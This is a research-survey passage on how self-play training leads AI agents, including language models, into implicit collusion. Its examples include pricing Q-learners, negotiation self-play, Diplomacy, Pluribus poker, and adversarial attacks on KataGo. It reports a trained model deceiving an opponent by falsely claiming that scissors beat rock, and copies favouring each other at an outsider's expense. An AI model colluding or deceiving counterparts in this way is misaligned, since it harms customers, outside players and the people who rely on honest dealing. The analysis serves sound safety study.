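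Without separate baselines, the reasoning the model wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With separate baselines, the average score rose from 40% to 47%.

Role-conditioned advantage estimation neither causes nor prevents collusion. Liu and colleagues' games are zero-sum, so their copies had nothing to gain by colluding. In the draw-bonus game, the baseline for a pair of safe players would settle at 0.6. An occasional attack would earn 0.65 on average, an advantage of 0.05, so the update would reinforce attacking. The update excludes the partner's return because it pairs each role's moves with that role's own return.

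### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

A learner can also account for its partner's future learning, an approach called opponent shaping. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) announced the first well-known method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which researchers at OpenAI and the University of Oxford published in 2018. A LOLA learner assumes that its partner will next take one ordinary gradient step, and considers how its own policy will affect that step.

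*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) writes out the update. With one parameter per player, it follows

∂V₁/∂a + η (∂V₁/∂b)(∂²V₂/∂a∂b),

where V₁ is the learner's return, V₂ the partner's, and η the size of the partner's expected step. The first term is the unilateral gradient, and ∂V₁/∂b is the partner's part again. The joint gradient adds the partner's part in full, as if the partner's weights always moved together with the learner's. LOLA scales it by how much the learner's policy can change what the partner learns next.

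In a single draw-bonus game that influence is small. Attacking gains 0.15 against an attacker and 0.05 against a safe player, so playing safe reduces the partner's gain from attacking by up to 0.10. At p = 0.5 the extra term is η × 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.02η, compared with −0.10 for the unilateral gradient. The extra term would reverse the direction of the update only if η exceeded 5, which is far too large a step size for a probability. Repeated games offer more influence because a policy can reciprocate the partner's earlier moves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

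LOLA's assumption is wrong when its partner is another LOLA learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each learner expects to shape the other without adapting itself. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that two LOLA learners cooperate when each looks a few of its partner's steps ahead, but try to extort each other when they look many steps ahead. Each then tries to make the other cooperate while keeping the larger share for itself.

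LOLA is also impractical for language models, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced a method that needs less computation, which Piche and colleagues adapted to language models. The method adds a term to each move's advantage, equal to a multiple of the partner's advantage times the learner's own recent advantages. The update therefore reinforces moves that help the partner when the learner has been doing well, and discourages them when the learner has been doing badly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, models trained this way averaged 2.96 per round with each other, compared with 1.0 without the extra term. Two of eight runs still ended in greedy play. The method needs the partner's advantages only during training, so the finished model's inputs would not reveal that it had been used.

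Shaping can benefit one player at the other's expense. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on the prisoner's dilemma. Two ordinary learners defected and got 1.00 each per round. When one of them updated only after observing its partner learn over five episodes, it got 3.96 and its partner got 0.10. Lee and colleagues' learned rule exploited ordinary learners but cooperated with its own copy. By the end of training against an ordinary learner, the partner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the rule in 16.4%. With its own copy, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds on average. Rules from different training runs cooperated with each other in much the same way, so the cooperation did not depend on an exact copy.

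*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reason to doubt that fixing the update would prevent collusion. Its agents maximised only their own reward, with no shaping term. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which. The agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they defected when they trained only against another learner or knew from the start whom they were facing.

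Weis and colleagues explain this by testing each step separately. An agent trained against varied partners learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it. A new agent trained against that one learned to extort it. Two extorting agents then pushed each other towards cooperation, first within games and later through changes to their weights. Training against varied partners made this cooperation possible, even though it is a natural remedy for habits that work only with a copy. The evidence comes from small networks in one game of 100 rounds, and the two learners did not share weights.

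## Simple learning agents in repeated games and markets

The clearest proof that self-play can produce collusion concerns Q-learning, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. A Q-learner keeps a table with an entry for each action in each situation. The entry estimates the discounted payoff from taking that action now and the best-rated actions afterwards. After each round, the learner moves the entry it just used towards a target, which is the payoff it received plus the discount factor γ times the highest entry for the new situation. The learning rate α is the fraction of the distance it moves. The learner normally takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it tries another.

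### One table for both players

Bertrand and colleagues studied two Q-learners that share one table in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The players remember only the last round, so the table has eight entries, one for each of the two actions in each of four situations. Each player looks up the last round from its own point of view, and only player 1's moves change the table.

A learner's table of estimates is a fixed point if playing by it leads the learner back to the same estimates. Only always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov have such a table; tit-for-tat does not. Bertrand and colleagues prove that learning can move from always defect to Pavlov.

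In their experiments, an agent receives 3.8 for betraying a cooperative partner, 3.6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1.8 for being betrayed. These payoffs follow from setting a parameter g, the incentive to cooperate, to 1.8. The discount factor is 0.6, well above the 0.125 that Pavlov needs here. Endless mutual defection is then worth 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5, and endless mutual cooperation is worth 9.

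Suppose the starting table favours defection in every situation, the last round was mutual defection, and the players never explore. Learning then passes through three policies:

| Policy | What the players do | Entries that change | Values they approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect every round | Defect after mutual defection | 5 |
| Lose-shift | Alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | Cooperate after mutual defection; defect after mutual cooperation | 7.5; 6.5 |
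| Pavlov | Cooperate every round | Cooperate after mutual cooperation | 9 |

In the first phase, the entry for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 5. The entry for cooperating there keeps its starting value because neither player tries it. If that value is above 5, the entry for defecting eventually drops below it and the learner switches to cooperation. Optimistic initial values have this effect because they make an untried action look better than one whose real value the learner has discovered.

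Both players use the same table, so they switch in the same round. Each receives 3.6 the first time it cooperates, whereas a lone cooperator would have received 1.8.

The policy is now lose-shift, which cooperates after mutual defection and defects after anything else. The players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the entry for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5. If the untried entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation started above 6.5, the falling entry eventually drops below it too. The players then cooperate every round, and the entry for doing so rises towards 9, so they have no reason to switch again.

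Theorem 3.2 guarantees this sequence when there is no exploration. With these payoffs, it requires the entry for cooperating after mutual defection to start between 5 and 6.5, and the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation to start between 6.5 and 9. The entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation must also start above the entry for defecting after mutual defection. The number of rounds in each phase is roughly proportional to 1/α.

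Two players that share one table and never explore always make the same choice, so they never reach the mismatches that Pavlov punishes. Pavlov's rule of defecting after a mismatch is left over from the starting table. The discount factor is high enough for this threat to deter a betrayal, but the players never encountered it during training.

Theorem 3.3 allows some exploration. If ε is small enough for Pavlov to remain a fixed point and α is small enough, the learners reach a cooperative policy with high probability in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. But the theorem counts both Pavlov and lose-shift as cooperative, so it is weaker than the paper's summary, which mentions only Pavlov. A pair playing lose-shift averages 2.8 per round, halfway between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Lose-shift isn't a fixed point, and the proof allows learners to move back and forth between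 it and always-defect before they reach Pavlov.

A designer might set optimistic values by accident. Bertrand and colleagues suggest starting from the values a learner would acquire against a partner that moves at random, and so cooperates half the time. Against this partner, defecting is worth 7.25 in every situation and cooperating 7.05, both far above the 5 that mutual defection is worth. These values break two of the conditions in Theorem 3.2, but the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration, the update rule leads from these values to lose-shift after three rounds and to Pavlov after nine.

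Bertrand and colleagues tested the algorithm at many combinations of learning and exploration rates, with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds at each. Cooperation was most likely when both rates were low, and no run achieved it at an exploration rate of 0.2. They say this is because Pavlov is no longer a fixed point, but by their formulas it remains one up to an exploration rate of about 0.26 with these payoffs. Frequent random moves may instead have disrupted the learning sequence.

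They also trained a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network. It first played a random partner and then itself, while exploration fell from 0.5 to 0.01. Over five runs, the network at first learned to cooperate even after a betrayal. Around iteration 6,000, it began to defect after a betrayal, which completed the Pavlov policy. Here the players explored enough to experience mismatches, so they learned the punishment during training. The paper's text gives a discount factor of 0.6 for all experiments, but its list of settings gives 0.8 for this one. Pavlov is an equilibrium at either value.

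The main limitation Bertrand and colleagues state is that both proofs depend on self-play. If each learner had its own table, one would usually try cooperating before the other did. It would get a payoff of 1.8 because its partner was still defecting, and its estimate of the value of cooperation would fall.

### Learners with separate tables

Learners can cooperate without a shared table, although sharing one seems to make cooperation much easier. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied two learners with separate tables and one round of memory, using an algorithm closely related to Q-learning. The same three policies are stable when exploration is low. Barfuss and Meylahn then measured how often learning reaches Pavlov under increasingly realistic assumptions.

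If both learners repeatedly switch to an exact best response to each other's last policy, at most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of policies lead to Pavlov. If they take small steps but still know each other's policies exactly, up to 40–50% of random starting tables lead to Pavlov, provided the learning and exploration rates are below about 0.1. When the learners had to estimate values from a limited sample of play, the share rose above 80% and came close to 100% at some settings.

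Surprisingly, worse information produced more cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random fluctuations move a pair away from always defect or grim trigger more easily than from Pavlov, so more pairs gradually end up at Pavlov. This is plausible because the share of pairs at the other two policies first rose and then fell during training.

Cooperation developed slowly. Learners that updated after every round needed about a million rounds, and those that updated after batches of a few thousand rounds needed about 100,000. Bertrand and colleagues' learners cooperated within 2,000. Their favourable starting values account for some of this difference, but sharing a table probably matters too, because each update changes both copies at once.

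### Two firms setting prices

Price competition offers far more choices than a prisoner's dilemma. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each firm used its own Q-learner, which took both prices from the previous round as input and chose one of 15 prices. Each Q-learner's table therefore covered 225 pairs of previous prices, with 15 possible next prices for each pair, for a total of 3,375 entries. Production cost 1 per unit. The equilibrium price for a single round was about 1.47, and two firms maximising their combined profit would have charged about 1.92.

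The firms started by choosing at random and explored less as training continued. Training stopped when neither firm's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took 850,000 rounds on average at typical settings. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule.

They measured success by profit gain, a scale on which 0% is the profit at the single-round equilibrium and 100% is the profit under perfect collusion. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across all combinations, and 85% at the setting they examined most closely. Gains were smaller with three or four firms but still substantial.

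Two checks suggested that the learners needed the possibility of punishment to keep profits high. When the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16%. Learners without memory, which can't react to a price cut, also made only modest gains. Part of these gains comes from the limited choice of prices, since rounding the equilibrium price up to the next available one gives a gain of about 12%.

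Calvano and colleagues then forced one firm in each trained pair to cut its price for a single round. The other firm cut its price in response, and both prices gradually returned to their earlier level. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, and they interpreted it that way.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the response with 1,024 newly trained pairs. After one firm's forced price cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier pattern, after 4.7 rounds on average. In 92% of pairs, the firm that made the forced cut earned less profit than it would have without the cut.

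### Cooperation without any threat

Some learners cooperate even though they can't punish. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza analysed Q-learners with no memory of past rounds, which keep a single estimate for each action. They found that these learners can cooperate in long, irregular cycles through a mechanism they called spontaneous coupling.

In the draw-bonus game, for example, suppose both learners play safe and estimate that safe play earns 0.6. Their occasional random attacks earn 0.65 on average, so one learner eventually estimates that attacking earns more and switches to it. Its partner now earns only 0.35 from safe play and soon switches too. Both then earn 0.5, and their estimates for attacking fall. They now rarely play safe, so their estimates for safe play still mostly reflect the period when both played safe, and stay above 0.5.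 The estimates for attacking soon fall below those for safe play, and both learners return to playing safe.

Each learner misjudges what it would earn by acting alone, because the two have usually changed their behaviour at about the same time. Neither is deterred by anything. A learner that returned to safe play well before its partner would earn 0.35 and discover its mistake. Copies that share a table can get out of step like this only through exploration, so coupling should be easier in self-play.

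The cycle depends on the learners updating their estimates of rarely used actions more slowly than their estimates of other actions. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that it disappears if the learner updates every action's estimate at the same speed. One way to do this is to tell the learner what each untaken action would have earned. In self-play, the designer controls the game engine and could often calculate these payoffs in a small game.

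Bertrand and colleagues point out that the memoryless model has no fixed point at which the learner rates cooperation above defection. At some settings, it has an extra equilibrium at which the learner rates the two equally and the players cooperate part of the time.

These results seem to conflict with the low profits of Calvano and colleagues' memoryless learners. The amount of exploration probably explains the difference. Banchio and Mantegazza's mechanism requires experiments to be rare, but a memoryless learner has only 15 entries to explore instead of 3,375, so the same schedule gives each entry about 225 times as many random trials.

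A randomised experiment supports the idea that firms can keep prices high without retaliation. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) used small Q-tables to set prices in a similar pricing game. Some agents kept the same partner throughout training, and others received a random partner at the end of each episode. Keeping the same partner raised average profits over training by 0.27 on the scale from competition to monopoly. The effect was positive in all 20 comparisons.

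In half of these comparisons the agents couldn't see their rival's price, so no policy could respond to a price cut. Keeping the same partner still raised profits, and by the end of training the difference was 0.52. Where agents could see the price, the effect had faded by then. Arslan and colleagues did not plan this breakdown in advance, so it deserves less confidence than the main result. They also tested whether spontaneous coupling explained the effect, but only about half of their predictions were in the right direction. Self-play against the current copy is an extreme case of keeping one partner, so it may be especially prone to this effect.

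### Genuine and spurious collusion

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. In 2023, Calvano and colleagues distinguished genuine from spurious collusion. As *Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarises the distinction, collusion is genuine when a reward-punishment scheme sustains high prices, and spurious when the algorithms merely fail to find a profitable price cut. Calvano and colleagues classified their own 2020 results as genuine because of the algorithms' response to forced price cuts and the effect of the discount factor. They identified optimistic initial values as a source of spurious collusion.

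By that standard, Bertrand and colleagues' result falls somewhere between the two. Optimistic values start the process, and without exploration the punishment is left over from learning and goes untested. But the resulting policy is an equilibrium.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute that the pricing results show genuine collusion. They froze their 1,024 trained pairs of agents to prevent further learning, then tested whether the apparent punishment had the features of real punishment.

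They first forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level instead of cutting it. The rival gained customers from this, yet cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it had when the other firm cut its price. This alone proves little, because a grim-trigger player also responds to any departure from the agreed price, whether or not the departure hurts it.

The return to high prices was weak evidence as well. Two fixed policies that depend only on the last pair of prices must eventually settle into a constant pair of prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 pairs of policies, all 225 possible combinations of prices led to the same outcome, so these pairs would have recovered from any disturbance. Even pairs with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, although they took almost three times as long as trained pairs.

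A real threat of punishment also failed to deter most of the firms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of the 2,048 trained firms with a grim-trigger player that started at a cooperative price, and 77% undercut it within four rounds, permanently losing its cooperation. Because the test changed the partner, however, it may show only that policies trained with one firm work badly with another.

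The best evidence against deterrence comes from calculating each firm's best response to the partner it trained with. A single price cut followed by a return to the old policy was usually unprofitable, as in the 2020 experiments. But a firm that planned its prices over many rounds could have increased its discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both firms were playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The firms had not discovered the profitable plans because they had almost stopped experimenting by the time their prices settled.

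This contradicts Calvano and colleagues, who found that about half of their sessions had reached a Nash equilibrium and that the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that Calvano and colleagues' calculation checked only one price change at a time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained differently, stopping after two million steps whether or not the policies had settled. When they trained five pairs using Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain from a best response was still 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to show how often genuine deterrence occurs, but the forced price cut test is no longer enough on its own to establish deterrence.

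A forced cut can also mislead because a firm with no interest in punishment may still lower its price as the most profitable reply to a cheaper competitor. Arslan and colleagues estimated that this reaction accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment in their experiment, counting only cases where the rival could see the cut. After they subtracted it, their test for learned punishment was inconclusive.

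Both kinds count as implicit collusion under the definition used here, because customers pay the same high price either way. The distinction matters more for detection, since an investigator who looks only for retaliation will miss spurious collusion. Calculating best responses distinguishes the two, because an agent could gain a lot by deviating from spurious collusion but nothing by deviating from a true equilibrium.

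### Learners that follow a policy gradient

Developers generally train language models with policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE rather than Q-learning, so evidence from Q-learners may exaggerate the risk of collusion between language models.

Arslan and colleagues first tried to train a small language model to set prices by policy gradient alone. It never reached a state they classed as collusive, which required profits above 0.6 on the scale from competition to monopoly, similar profits for both firms, and apparent punishment of price cuts. A simple table trained with the same gradient rule also failed, even when they gave it the relevant information about past prices. Q-learning on the same table succeeded, so the learning rule made the difference, at least for the amount of training they could run. They therefore added a Q-table to their agents.

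*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared three algorithms and found that tabular learners colluded most. Deep Q-networks colluded less, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, produced lower prices than deep Q-networks. The paper suggests that deep Q-networks keep prices higher because they rely on old experience and explore too little. Stale estimates also drive spontaneous coupling. A policy-gradient learner compares actions using recent games, which reflect its partner's recent behaviour, so it is less likely to keep outdated estimates.

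These failures to collude are consistent with the unilateral gradient in the draw-bonus game, which always favours attack, and with the greedy play of Piche and colleagues' language models. But policy-gradient learners can collude. Possnig (2023) analysed actor-critic learners, which combine a policy gradient with learned value estimates, in a market where firms choose quantities. *Learning to Charge More* reports that these learners have a positive probability of reaching a collusive equilibrium if they can condition on more than the last price. A language model with a transcript of the whole episode has much more information than the last price.

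*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that learners with neural networks reached collusive strategies faster than Q-learning in some runs. Unlike Q-learners, they began raising prices as soon as they could. Policy gradient may therefore have failed to reach collusion in other experiments partly because of short training or limited information. On present evidence, plain policy gradient seems less likely than Q-learning to discover collusion, but nobody has established by how much.

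### Petrol stations in Germany

Field evidence on pricing algorithms comes from German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied how adopting these tools affected profit margins. According to Bertrand and colleagues, margins rose only when several competitors used them. Sivachandran and Paleja describe the study as finding that margins in two-station markets increased if both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing.

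This pattern fits collusion better than the simplest alternative, that the software just predicted demand more accurately. If better prediction were the cause, a station that adopted the software alone should have gained too. But other explanations remain. Brown and MacKay (2023), whom Arslan and colleagues cite, showed that algorithms that react quickly to a rival's price can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium.

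The stations are also unlikely to have learned the way the simulated firms did. At one price change an hour, the 850,000 rounds that Calvano and colleagues' learners typically needed would take 97 years. Firms could shorten this by training their software in a simulated market before using it. If they trained it against copies of itself, any tendency to keep prices high would already be in place when it first faced a real competitor, although that tendency might not last if the competitor used different software.

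## Self-play in negotiation, Diplomacy, poker and Go

In the pricing simulations, researchers could calculate what a firm would gain by deviating. In larger games, they usually have to find out by experiment. They give a trained policy new partners or opponents and compare its scores with those it gets when playing with or against a copy of itself.

### One negotiation game with three objectives

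In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to play Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a shared pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the three types, and the highest possible score is 10. The players exchange messages until one submits a private list of the objects it wants, and the other must then submit its own list. If the two lists add up exactly to the shared pool, each player gets what it listed. Otherwise both get nothing.

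The three versions of the game differ only in the reward. If the players score X and Y points, the first receives X + λY and the second Y + λX. With λ = 0, each player receives its own points, a setting Liao and colleagues call semi-competitive. With λ = 1, both receive the total as a team reward. With λ = −1, each receives its own points minus the other's, and the game is zero-sum.

The training method was filtered behaviour cloning, which is simpler than a policy gradient. In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games. Each game produced two transcripts, one from each player's side, each with that player's reward. The program kept the transcripts with above-average rewards and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. Copies of the new model then played the next round, and training continued for up to ten rounds.

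Liao and colleagues tested the semi-competitive and cooperative models with copies and with crowdworkers, who earned most of their pay from the points they scored. The table gives results before and after training:

| | Semi-competitive | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Score with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Games with a copy that ended in a deal | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
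| Games with people that ended in a deal | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |

Scores rose by a factor of 14 to 17 with copies and 2.5 to 6 with people. In the semi-competitive game, nearly all of the gain came from closing more deals. The score with a copy, divided by the share of games that ended in a deal, was about 6 points per deal both before and after training. In games with people, the correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.29 overall, but −0.04 among games that ended in a deal. The model had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing objects, but not to bargain better.

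The filter helps explain this. The average reward in the first round was about 0.4, so a transcript passed if its player scored even one point. At that stage the filter selected for reaching any deal and hardly distinguished good deals from bad ones.

This cooperation is desirable because a deal leaves both players better off than no deal and harms nobody else. Most of the improvement also carried over to games with people who were playing for their own money. The result would be more worrying if the designer had wanted a tough negotiator, because the model showed no sign of becoming one even though its score with a copy of itself rose fourteenfold.

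The copies also cooperated in the cooperative game, as intended, but the model's habits worked better with its copy than with people. Copies sent each other long messages that often gave their exact point values. Some people did not read the long messages in full. By the end of training, 90% of games between copies reached a division in which neither player could score more without the other scoring less, compared with 38% of games with people. The score with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round.

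In the strictly competitive game, the average reward is always zero, and a deal can put only one player ahead. Because so few transcripts earned a positive reward, Liao and colleagues also kept those with a reward of zero if the game had ended in a deal. Copies of the model then made more and more deals with each other, but the model failed to reach a deal in about 95% of preliminary games with people and did not improve against GPT-4.

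The model had learned to list what the other player should get. Suppose the players agree that one will take three books and the other two hats and a ball. If both list the other's share, the lists still add up to the pool, but each player receives the share meant for the other. If only one player does this, both lists contain the same objects and neither player scores.

This is a convention. Two copies could have made deals equally well by listing their own shares, so listing the other's share didn't benefit them by harming anyone. But the change to the filter created an opening for collusion. Although the game was zero-sum, both copies' transcripts would be kept if they agreed on an even split and discarded if they failed to agree. A designer who checks only the rules of the game would miss this kind of joint gain.

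A model can also get worse at playing with people while its score with a copy of itself barely changes. In another experiment, Liao and colleagues started self-play from a model already trained on GPT-4's semi-competitive games. Between the second and third rounds of self-play, its score with a copy fell from 5.8 to 5.6, while its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6.

### Negotiation since 2025

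Piche and colleagues got the opposite result in their splitting games, where ordinary self-play made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models greedy. The rule for conflicting claims probably explains much of the difference. In Deal or No Deal, a player who claims too much gets nothing unless the other player gives way. The splitting games divide the items in proportion to the claims, so claiming everything is always the best choice within a round. The training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

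They also trained a new model against a fixed opponent to test whether the opponent could be exploited. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that they ran with little reasoning, the new model began taking a growing share after about 50 training steps. The game gives the higher valuation to whoever holds the winning hand in rock-paper-scissors. The new model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Against a model trained with Advantage Alignment, the new model found no such way to exploit its opponent and learned to cooperate. The Advantage Alignment model had therefore been cooperating with its copy reciprocally, and a selfish opponent couldn't simply take advantage of it.

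Models can also learn to negotiate well against others. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on rewards calculated from the economic outcome. In held-out tests, the model earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, and it remained effective against stronger counterparties it had not faced before.

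*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) compares self-play methods in adversarial language games. Players trade five types of resource, which each player values differently. If each player is rewarded for its own gain, two copies can raise their joint return by trading well, which is presumably what the designer wants. If the reward depended only on who gained more, trading well could not raise their joint return.

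### Seven-player Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All players choose their orders at the same time, and in the no-press version they can't send messages. A unit can support an attack by another unit, even another player's, but only if the two orders match exactly. Players therefore need temporary allies, although their final scores always add up to 1.

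In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. On each turn, DORA takes a limited set of promising orders for every player, calculates an approximate equilibrium among them, and trains its networks towards the result. It also tries small changes to good orders, because a random set of orders is almost never useful.

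In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. Even in this version, an opponent trained to beat DORA won about 90% of games.

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one program among six copies of another. Equal players would each score 14.3% on average. The programs included SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games, and a "human-started" program, which used DORA's basic learning method but began from networks trained on human games.

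| Lone player | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored 22.8% when playing against six copies of DipNet, an older program based on human games, so it was not a weak player in general. But it scored less than an equal share when playing against SearchBots, and a single SearchBot scored almost nothing against DORAs.

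The most informative test used two DORA runs that differed only in their random seed. A lone player from one run scored 7.5% among six copies from the other, and 3.2% the other way round. A difference in strength can't explain both low scores, because a stronger program should have scored above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, when it was the lone player. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest the runs reached different equilibria. For example, two allies must agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and a player used to the opposite choice will issue orders that don't match.

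Convention is therefore the best explanation, but it can still harm the outsider. When six copies understand one another and the seventh player doesn't, they gain what that player loses, so the outcome alone resembles collusion. Deliberate-looking favouritism is less likely because copies of DORA filled all seven seats in training, so their total score was fixed and there was no outsider to exploit. Two or three copies could still have learned to gang up on another, as the theory of team games allows. The scores don't show whether DORA's copies attacked the outsider more often than they would have attacked a copy in the same position.

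Later Diplomacy programs drew more on human play or on language models. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) kept the learned policy close to human play, which should leave less room for private conventions. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to choose moves. For the version of the game with messages, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning can make a language model negotiate more like human players.

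### Five copies of Pluribus against one person

Self-play worked much better in six-player poker. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, which learned its basic strategy by playing copies of itself for eight days on a single server. After each practice hand, the program calculated what one player would have earned from every other available action if the others had kept their strategies. It then made the better actions more likely. During real games, Pluribus refined this strategy by searching ahead.

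In Brown and Sandholm's first test, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second test, the professionals Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies. They lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

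Brown and Sandholm argue that the copies in the second test "could not intentionally collude", although the setting looks ideal for it, because Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents or know who they are. A copy therefore can't identify another copy and choose to help it, and it can't reward or punish a player in a later hand for what happened in an earlier one.

Implicit collusion can arise from a fixed strategy that treats everyone alike, because the strategy can still favour players who share it. One example is the rule of always raising after another player raises. *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) points out that poker players can signal to each other within the rules without sharing any winnings, and suggests that this may matter even in the very small game it studies. That game also has three different equilibria for some pot sizes.

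With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy also loses its guarantee. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far apart as possible. Every equilibrium spaces them evenly, but players who follow different equilibria are spaced unevenly. In a six-player game, five copies of one program would play the same equilibrium, but the sixth player might not. The missing guarantee may not matter much in practice. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) found that an equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker did well against ten programs from a class project.

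Unilateral strength is the simplest explanation of Pluribus's results, because it won with no other copies at the table. In training, the six copies also couldn't raise their combined winnings, which always added up to zero. None of the four explanations is needed, but the tests don't exclude a small contribution from collusion or convention. The two win rates can't settle this, because the first is what one Pluribus won from five people and the second is what one person lost to five copies combined. A better comparison would put the same person against five equally strong programs from separate training runs.

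### Untested weaknesses in Go

Wang and colleagues found their attacks on KataGo by training an adversary against a frozen copy of it. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict replies when it searched ahead. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained again, which produced the attack on ring-shaped groups.

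KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before it lost the group. More search reduced the problem, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

KataGo's weakness to this attack is a blind spot. If a copy had discovered the attack during training, it would have won with it, and the update would have reinforced it. Training therefore gave the right incentive, but neither copy found the moves. High exploitability alone would not show that the weakness is a blind spot, because firms in spurious collusion also overlook profitable deviations. Unlike two copies of KataGo, however, those firms have a joint gain.

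From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary then almost always lost, but after further training it won 47% of games against a strong version of KataGo. This suggests that KataGo's lack of exposure to the attack was not the only problem.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again and tried two others. They gave each defended program 65,536 search steps per move, twice the number at which they estimate that the transformer program plays at a top human level:

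| Defence | Games lost to a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training from example positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% |
| A transformer in place of a convolutional network | 78% |

All three adversaries used versions of the ring attack. The nine-round defence made attacks harder. Another adversary beat that program in 81% of games at 512 search steps, but in only 4% at 4,096.

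Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They suggest that playing only an identical opponent discourages exploration, but they didn't train a Go program without self-play to check. Their nine-round defence weakens the explanation somewhat, because 18% of its games were against an adversary and the program still failed to learn a general defence, although a few unusual opponents may not be enough to teach one.

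More recent experiments show similar fragility in other games. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the actions available to agents trained by self-play. In the Leduc family of small poker games, targeted removal did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in the smallest game and 4.8 times as much in the largest. Further training did not help the agents recover.

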